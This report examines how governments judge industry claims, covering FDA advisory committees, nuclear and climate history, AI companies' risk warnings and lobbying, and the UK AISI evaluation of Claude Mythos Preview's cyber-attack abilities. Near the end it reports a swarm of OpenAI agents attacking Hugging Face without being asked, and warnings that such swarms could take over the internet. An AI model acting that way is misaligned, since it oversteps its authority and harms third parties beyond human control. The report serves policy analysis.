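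The weakness of the system is that the fee law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next version, including its own performance targets, with the companies it regulates. The two sides finished technical talks on the terms for 2028 to 2032 in May 2026, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026), and the FDA published the proposed terms in August. If Congress does not renew the law by 30 September 2027, the agency loses its power to collect the fees. Some FDA staff also later go to work for the companies. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data.

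### Who sits on the committee

The FDA also puts difficult questions to committees of outside experts, many of them academics who may consult for drug companies or own shares in them. It usually follows their advice, though it does not have to. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that when the FDA and its committees disagreed between 2010 and 2021, the FDA was more often the one in favour of approval.

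Journalists did much to expose the committee members' conflicts of interest. Public Citizen's *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* describes how a newspaper found that two members of a committee on the safety of troglitazone, a diabetes drug, had significant ties to its manufacturer. Another newspaper found that 92% of drug committee meetings between January 1998 and June 2000 included at least one member with a conflict.

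Evidence that such ties were associated with different votes came later. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), two earlier studies, one of which the FDA commissioned, found no statistically significant link. Genevieve Pham-Kanter then analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years for *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014). Compared with members who had no ties, members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties was equally likely to vote either way, these differences would raise the probability of a favourable vote from 50% to about 60% and 83% respectively. Members with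 ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members without ties.

These figures do not prove that money changed anyone's vote, because a company may invite doctors who already like its drugs onto its advisory board. There is also evidence against simply excluding people with ties. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. After Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval became more common, perhaps because experts who know a field well are quicker to see what is wrong with a drug.

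The current rules try to balance these risks. Committee members must declare their financial interests before a meeting. The FDA can then exclude a member or, if it needs the person's expertise enough, grant a waiver, which it must publish with its reasons. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, covers 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. The FDA invited an average of about 29 members to each meeting, excluded members 15 times in all and granted one waiver. It also let members take part seven times despite a relationship that might make them look partial. More than 13 years after Congress told the FDA to issue guidance on how it decides such cases, it had not finished doing so.

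In April 2025 the FDA went further and announced that employees of companies it regulates could no longer be official committee members unless the law required it. It allowed rare exceptions when only a company employee has the necessary expertise.

Barring employees leaves other interests in place. Kanter and Mankowitz's *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026) found that at 38% of meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one member representing patients or the public was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. Many members did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting. In July 2026, seven members of an FDA panel due to discuss peptides had ties to businesses in that trade, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory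 committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026).

### Nuclear power: one agency as promoter and regulator

In nuclear power, the conflict of interest lay partly within the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear industry and licensing its reactors. The engineers who knew most about reactor accidents worked for manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse, or for laboratories that the AEC funded at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and in Idaho.

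The most serious dispute was about emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor can lose the water that cools its fuel. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and the metal tubes that hold it may soon fail unless a backup system floods the core. Nobody had tried this on a full-size reactor, so the AEC relied on calculations. When engineers in Idaho tested a small mock-up in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break before reaching the core. The AEC replied that the mock-up was too unlike a real reactor to settle the question, and in June 1971 it issued interim rules that allowed licensing to continue.

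The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the rules, and the AEC held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973 in which critics could cross-examine the government's experts. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge testified that he doubted the interim rules and named about thirty other specialists at the AEC's laboratories and contractors who had reservations. Witnesses from Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that ran the Idaho tests, described how the AEC had restricted circulation of their safety reports. The AEC controlled these witnesses' budgets, so they were testifying against their own interest.

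In December 1973 the AEC lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel tubes in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required more cautious calculations. Congress broke up the agency in 1974, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reactor development to a separate body. The hearings were only one reason for the breakup, since the 1973 oil crisis had also created demand for a single energy research agency. The commission took over the AEC's regulatory staff, who continued to judge reactors but no longer worked for an agency that also had to promote them.

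Starting in 1978, after the hearings, engineers in Idaho simulated large pipe breaks in a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed much cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted. The dissenters were right that the AEC had licensed reactors without adequate evidence, but the cooling systems were probably better than they had feared.

### Fossil fuels: accurate forecasts and public doubt

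Exxon began studying the greenhouse effect seriously in the late 1970s. In 1977 one of its senior scientists, James Black, told executives that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. The company later equipped a tanker to measure carbon dioxide and employed climate modellers.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published in *Science* in 2023 by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compared warming projections in the company's internal documents and its scientists' papers from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures later recorded. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. The projections' average skill score was 72%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming no change. The projections that the NASA scientist James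 Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Exxon publicly cast doubt on the same science. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry congress in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. In 2000 the company ran an advertisement describing climate science as "unsettled".

The contradiction came to light in 2015, when reporters at InsideClimate News and, separately, the *Los Angeles Times* and Columbia University's journalism school published investigations based on archives and interviews with former employees. ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 findings by repeating that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. The company argues that its critics present ordinary internal debate as a disinformation campaign. It also cites a 2019 judgment by a New York court that the state had not proved the company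 misled investors. But that case was about how ExxonMobil accounted for the future costs of climate policy, and the judge said he was not absolving the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

A better argument in Exxon's defence is that its scientists published many of their findings, some of the projections came from outside researchers' models, and universities and government laboratories were reaching similar results. Officials could have learned what Exxon knew without asking Exxon. The company did most of its damage by disputing public knowledge. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe this as part of a "deny and delay" strategy, also used over tobacco, acid rain and ozone, in which industries insist that there is not yet enough evidence to act. They quote three such statements without naming the sources and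 ask readers to guess which is about AI. The statements come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about a California AI bill. They are strikingly similar, but this does not show that the AI letter was wrong, since people also ask for more evidence when there is too little.

No regulator had the power to demand Exxon's forecasts, and no later rule granted it. In 1988, governments instead set up their own source of advice, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which later adopted conflict-of-interest rules for its authors. American states and cities have also sued oil companies over what the companies told the public.

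### Ozone: when the producer changed sides

Industry knowledge can also help regulators, even when a company has a commercial motive for sharing it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, spent years disputing the evidence, but it promised in advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

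In 1986 DuPont backed international limits on CFCs. The following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel convened by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well as the Antarctic, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, had followed the panel's work and explained its findings to management.

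The company could also profit from regulation. CFCs were cheap commodities that brought in about 2% of its revenue. Substitutes would sell for much more, but customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that regulation suited DuPont for this reason. The timing partly supports this argument, since DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. Its support for the treaty was therefore weak evidence that CFCs were dangerous. Governments did not need to rely on it, because satellites and ground stations had independently measured the loss of ozone.

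Governments needed companies to tell them how quickly the world could manage without CFCs. Under the Montreal Protocol, engineers from firms that used the gases sat on expert panels that worked out which uses could end and when. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives these panels much of the credit for how fast governments tightened the limits. Many of the engineers worked for companies that bought CFCs from chemical manufacturers, so they had no reason to exaggerate how hard the gases were to replace.

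### How far the comparison with AI goes

The biggest difference between drugs and AI is that the FDA can demand data before a drug goes on sale and refuse approval if the data are poor. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release, and government testers still depend on developers for access. There is also usually no official account to compare with the company's. Lurie could compare press releases with the FDA's letters, but when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on the causes, according to Casper and colleagues.

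Registration would be easier to copy because it does not require the power to refuse approval. If developers had to list their safety tests before running them, officials would know when a result was missing. But a drug trial takes months or years and involves outside hospitals, whereas a developer can run an AI test privately in an afternoon, change the settings and run it again, so a register would work only if somebody could inspect the developer's computer logs.

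The FDA's rules on committee members would be harder to apply to AI. The FDA can exclude company employees because university doctors understand drugs too. It makes an exception when only people inside a company have the expertise, which it expects to happen in "rare circumstances", but on questions about unreleased AI models the exception would apply most of the time. Pham-Kanter's finding about experts with ties to several companies also doesn't fit AI well, because a vote on one drug can help one company and hurt its rival, while rival AI labs may all want the same thing from a law.

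The AEC's history is most relevant to governments that want to both promote and regulate AI. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business. CAISI does not license models, so its position is less compromised than the AEC's was, but a department that wants American companies to beat foreign competitors has a reason to prefer favorable findings about their models. The hearings of 1972 and 1973 also suggest that governments could address this problem without a new agency by letting informed critics who have the internal documents question technical staff in public.

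Outsiders could measure the atmosphere for themselves in the climate and ozone cases, but they cannot test an AI model that exists only on its developer's computers. The direction of the bias is also harder to predict in AI. Exxon, and for years DuPont, played down the dangers of their products, while several AI companies have publicly warned that theirs could cause a catastrophe.

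## Company risk warnings: against their own interest, or a way to keep rivals out

AI company executives often tell governments that their own products could help people make biological weapons or escape human control. Such a warning is strong evidence only if a false alarm would harm the company, so officials need to know what companies gain and lose by warning.

People who follow the industry explain the warnings in four ways: as honesty that goes against the company's interest, as an attempt to keep rivals out, as marketing, or as sincere belief that is also profitable. Officials can compare the predictions of each explanation with what the companies have done.

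### Four explanations

The companies say they are being honest about AI's risks at the expense of their own interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always told the public about these risks and argued for regulation, "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to follow its mission.

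Moat-building means supporting rules because they burden rivals more than oneself. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture regulation by lobbying. Two years later David Sacks, a technology investor who ran AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of his statements. Sacks accepts that loss of control and mass unemployment are legitimate worries, but thinks the companies exaggerate them far beyond the evidence. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to control the whole industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely. Amodei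 called this an "outrageous lie", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

Huang also thinks the warnings are marketing. In September 2026 he said AI labs were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products, and asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly mocked Anthropic's publicity for Mythos, a model that is good at finding software weaknesses. He compared the publicity to announcing a bomb and then threatening to drop it on the customer.

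Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is more concerned with what the warnings leave out. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argued that attention to AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of armed forces' existing use of AI for surveillance and targeting. Wei and colleagues would call this shift in attention agenda-setting.

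A sincere warning can also benefit the company that issues it. Karpf (2026), who studies the manifestos of technology executives, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei means what he writes and has a conscience. But Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

| If the explanation is | the company should |
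|---|---|
| costly candour | accept rules that hurt it, and keep warning after its warnings have cost it money |
| moat-building | back rules that cost rivals more than itself, and warn more as rivals catch up |
| marketing | warn mainly about abilities that customers will pay for, close to product launches and share sales, and have no need of a law |
| sincere belief that pays | back laws that mostly require what it already does, and resist those that threaten its position |

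The critics also have commercial interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away and would have suffered under rules against doing so. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the labs slowed down. These interests don't justify ignoring the critics, but officials should discount their accusations as they discount the companies' warnings.

### What the companies say

The Financial Times measured how much the companies talk about danger in official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic and Amodei, and by OpenAI and Altman, from the first half of 2026. Five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 of OpenAI's, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The South Korean site Digital Today reports that Anthropic used "risk" 336 times and OpenAI 30 times, "safeguard"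 121 and 33 times, and "vulnerability" 128 and 10 times.

This gap is hard to explain only by a wish to keep rivals out. Both companies sell access to models that they keep on their own servers, and both would benefit from rules that kept rivals out, yet OpenAI seldom mentioned danger. The counts for individual words give some support to the marketing explanation. The gap is widest for "vulnerability", which is what Mythos is good at finding, and narrowest for "safeguard". But a word count cannot distinguish a sentence that calls a model dangerous from one that calls it safe. This count also covers only half a year, so it does not show whether either company's warnings have increased.

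Khlaaf's criticism fits Anthropic only in part. The company writes a great deal about future biological attacks, but it has also fought the US Department of Defense over surveillance and military uses of its models, and in February 2026 the department designated it a supply-chain risk. A company using distant dangers to distract officials from its present business would have avoided that dispute.

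Anthropic's warnings also hurt the company. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using its newest models, and some technologists blamed its own warnings. LeCun said that Amodei was "reaping what he sowed". By the logic of the hearsay rule, Anthropic's warnings before the ban are weak evidence of candour, because it may not have foreseen the ban. Its later warnings are stronger evidence, because by then it knew that a government might act on them against its wishes.

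### What the companies did about the laws

The best-known example of the moat argument dates from May 2023, when Altman asked US senators for a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw the licences. Developers of open models objected that a leading company was asking the government to keep out its competitors. Altman had told the senators, though, that the rules should exempt small companies and open-source projects below a certain level of capability.

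OpenAI's other dealings with officials do not look like an attempt to keep rivals out. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had privately urged European officials the year before not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He never attached the licensing proposal to a bill, so OpenAI gave up nothing by making it.

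The table shows what four companies said and did about five measures. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, regulates general-purpose models partly through a voluntary code of practice. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires those developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Federal pre-emption means a national law overriding such state laws.

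| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lobbied in 2022 for lighter treatment. Altman spoke of leaving Europe in May 2023, then backed down. Signed the code in July 2025. | Signed the code in July 2025. | Signed the code in July 2025, while warning that the Act could slow Europe down. | Refused to sign the code in July 2025. |
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Opposed it in August 2024 and asked for federal rules instead. | Asked for changes in July 2024. After amendments, wrote in August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. | Opposed it in 2024. | Opposed it in 2024. |
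| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Asked in August 2025 that signing the EU code or a federal agreement should count as compliance. | Endorsed it in September 2025. | Did not endorse it. A trade group that Google helps to fund opposed it. | Set up a California super PAC in August 2025, then called the signed law a positive step. |
| RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Voiced support in December 2025 and asked for a federal law. | Called the bill too broad in June 2025, then welcomed the signed law. | Took no prominent public position. | An alliance that Meta co-founded opposed it in June 2025. |
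| Federal pre-emption | Asked the White House for it in March 2025. | Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state laws in June 2025. The company's own draft bill of October 2026 included pre-emption. | Asked the White House for it in March 2025. | Lobbied for the ten-year ban, as the *Financial Times* reported in June 2025. |

If large companies were warning of risks to keep rivals out, we would expect them to back rules with high thresholds, which apply only to a few firms that can afford to comply. Three of the four companies opposed SB 1047, which had such a threshold. Apart from Anthropic, the companies mostly preferred weaker rules or none, as the specialists interviewed by Wei and colleagues had feared. OpenAI described great dangers in public and then resisted the bills that addressed them, which is consistent with its warnings having required little sacrifice.

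Anthropic's record is more consistent with sincere warnings that also serve its interests than with warnings that go against them. According to the news site Truthout, it supported a landmark safety law in California only after helping to weaken some of the key safeguards. This description fits SB 1047. Before Anthropic gave its qualified approval, legislators had dropped a proposed state agency and limited the state's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that the original version would punish companies for guesses about risks that nobody yet understood. The objection may have been right, and it also spared Anthropic the part of the bill most likely to constrain it.

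The companies and their leaders have also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, American political funds that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Truthout, the largest donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC with $100 million to spend, include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In 2026 the super PAC spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $40 million to another network, Public First Action, which spent $12 million supporting Bores. Brockman gave as an individual, so OpenAI can still claim to favour regulation. Bores mocked the company's lobbyists for claiming to have supported "all the bills they lobbied against".

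Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the sum alone is weak evidence of conviction. Some of the spending had little to do with safety law. Public First Action spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, against a progressive challenger, and it praised Josh Gottheimer, whom Leading the Future had endorsed. Progressive Democrats want to slow the building of data centres, which Anthropic and OpenAI both need.

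### Who would pay

A law keeps rivals out only if it costs them more, relative to their size, than it costs the company that backs it. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, a figure New York also adopted. Start-ups that train small models, or build products on other companies' models, therefore have almost nothing to do under the state laws. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

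The laws also cost Anthropic little. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Its endorsement of SB 53 was therefore weak evidence that it would accept substantial costs.

The moat argument is stronger for companies just above the thresholds, because some costs hardly shrink with size. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. A developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 40% of it on the same service. But it would probably need fewer evaluators, and a government could pay for them or have companies share them, so how much the rules keep rivals out depends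 on details that the legislature controls.

In July 2026 Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but called for mandatory safety tests of all models before release, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can respond to a bad test result by filtering requests, monitoring users or withdrawing the model later. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this, so the same test may prevent it from releasing a model that a closed company could release.

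Amodei says he worries about open models because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to a model that anyone can run. A rule can burden open developers more because it serves to keep rivals out, or because their models really are harder to make safe. Evidence from people with the opposite interest helps in judging between these explanations. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wants American labs to release more open models. Yet its *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests which found that Chinese open models are far easier than American ones to talk out of their safety rules. This supports some testing of open models, though it does not show that American open models are unsafe.

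The newest version of the moat argument also concerns China. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the largest American labs are warning about AI risks while low-priced open-weight models from China are cutting into their business advantage, and puts the gap between open and closed models at about four months. Chinese models attract customers mainly through low prices, because any company with servers can offer them and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

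The timing of some warnings fits the view that they are a way to keep rivals out. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic. That month an OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). American start-ups that run on Chinese models asked the White House not to restrict them. These start-ups would bear much of the cost of such curbs, and one founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die".

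But Chinese competition cannot explain why the warnings began. Amodei worked on AI's risks as early as 2016, and in July 2023 he told the Senate that the scaling of open models was going down "a very dangerous path", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter hostile to him. China's open models did not yet threaten Anthropic's sales. OpenAI's conduct also counts against the view that the warnings are meant to keep rivals out, since it joined dozens of companies in urging Washington not to curb open models. Anthropic did not sign their letter, and Sacks and others took this as a sign that it wanted to hamstring its Chinese competitors. Amodei said Anthropic did not sign because he disagreed with the letter's claim that open models make safeguards easier to develop.

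### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's essay of September 2026 is the hardest case to judge, because he called for slowing the improvement of AI models, which could hurt Anthropic, but published the essay two months before the company sold its shares. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Unlike most warnings of catastrophe, this one has a date, so by September 2027 officials can have independent testers check, on closed networks, whether any model has come close to this ability.

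He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require exemptions from antitrust law. Governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, especially China.

Responses to the essay largely followed commercial position. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed it. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a much smaller Canadian developer, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also rejected an industry-wide slowdown and said his company had delayed its own Muse agent without demanding that rivals do the same. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the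 Chinese state newspaper Global Times, concluded that the American companies wanted to preserve their market dominance.

President Trump called fears of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. On that view, the executives' enthusiasm for regulation is a reason to expect the rules to suit them.

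This explanation leaves out that Altman accepted outside evaluators but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, the part of the plan most useful to a cartel. It also leaves out that some people with no company to protect want much stronger restrictions than Amodei does. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the academics who criticised "deny and delay" strategies, called for an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier development. His view is better evidence of danger than the agreement of four executives who would all benefit from an exemption.

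Sacks argued more simply that if the companies feared superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, they could agree not to build it and needed no law. Anthropic partly answered him on 30 November, when Amodei announced in Part 2 that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

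Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, smaller research runs continued, and the company's new products came out as usual. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in its October stock-market filing. The newsletter still believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but it is hard to tell whether investors were unconcerned about the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

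The newsletter also argues that Anthropic's warnings always come close to a product launch or a share sale, as the marketing explanation predicts. The dates are right, but they are weak evidence. Anthropic launched models on 22 September and 9 November, published its filing on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 fall within eleven days of one of these events, so an essay published on a random date would probably also have come close to one.

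Anthropic's lobbying is more revealing than its timing. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which critics said included parts of SB 53, a law Anthropic had endorsed a year before. Two days after the full text emerged, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the wording on state laws.

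Part 2, published six weeks later, asks for much more. Amodei wants government testers or licensed outsiders to examine models, and an agency that can block dangerous ones. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next. He would let states go further than federal law in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Criticism may have changed Anthropic's mind since the draft, or Anthropic may ask for less in private than in public. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability but notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. He also thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators all the access it promised.

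The proposed wait comes closest to a rule against Anthropic's own interest, because it would bind American companies at or near the frontier and leave Chinese ones free to continue. But Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy and action against Chinese companies that copy American models, which would reduce that disadvantage and hurt foreign rivals. Officials could test his conviction by drafting the wait and the liability rules without an antitrust exemption and seeing whether Anthropic's lobbyists support the bill. Tech Trenches points out that Part 2 gives no bill text, sponsor or committee for the wait, whereas the October draft was 37 pages long.

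## How governments check what companies say about a model

Officials can consider a company's motives when deciding how far to discount its warnings, but sometimes they can do better by having somebody test the model. Four steps usually separate a company's announcement from a government's response, and the company controls the first two.

| Step | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
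| Claim | The company, which decides what to announce and with what evidence | The evidence is missing, selective or confidential |
| Access | The company, unless a law obliges it to open the model | The company refuses, delays or sets narrow terms |
| Independent test | The testers, within the time and permissions they have | The test covers only part of the claim, or the testers cannot publish what they found |
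| Decision | Ministers and officials | They overstate the result, or act without one |

In 2026 something went wrong at each of these steps.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at finding weaknesses in software to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it let about 50 partner organisations use the model to repair their own software. The evidence came from Anthropic's own staff. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. They said they had found thousands of severe flaws but could not describe most of them, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% and the details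 would help attackers.

Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims hard to verify. To partly make up for it, they reported that contractors had checked 198 of the model's bug reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. They also published hashes of the documents they were withholding. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, so anyone who later receives the document can recalculate the code to check that nobody has altered it. Hashes stop a company from inventing a discovery afterwards, but they don't show that the discovery is as serious as the company says.

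Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of the labs' warnings, objected in comments published by the AI Now Institute that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate. She added that withholding the model kept independent experts from checking the claims. Her point about false positives was largely right. Carlini and colleagues had said that an earlier model's 112 bug reports on the Firefox browser were all genuine, but software can automatically confirm bugs of that kind. The 89% figure measured agreement about severity. Anthropic also sends the bugs that look most severe to its human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample of the thousands.

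Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the institute published its results within six days. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

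Ten attempts are a small sample, and a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times in ten. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, since nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

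The test therefore confirmed that the model was much better than its predecessors at carrying out attacks. It did not cover Anthropic's most striking claims, about zero-days in every major operating system and browser and thousands of severe flaws. The institute used targets it controlled and left real-world systems to future work.

On 15 April, two days after the results came out, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed before. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, writes that few governments have responded so fast to a development in AI, and gives some of the credit to the institute's unusual freedom over pay and hiring.

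The ministers relied on the test rather than on Anthropic's announcement, but they left out the institute's caveat about undefended networks. About a week later, the communications regulator Ofcom cited the same test in a letter and called the model "incrementally more capable". The institute had called Mythos Preview a step up at a time when models were already improving fast, so the ministers treated this as a large advance and Ofcom as a small one. The difference did little harm here, because the ministers asked companies only for ordinary precautions, such as installing updates and making backups, which would be sensible even if Mythos were no better than its rivals.

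Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) later supplied the missing figures. By 22 May, reviewers, nearly all of them from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were genuine but only 62.4% were high or critical. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws the model had rated that severe would be rated correctly, which supports the claim of "thousands".

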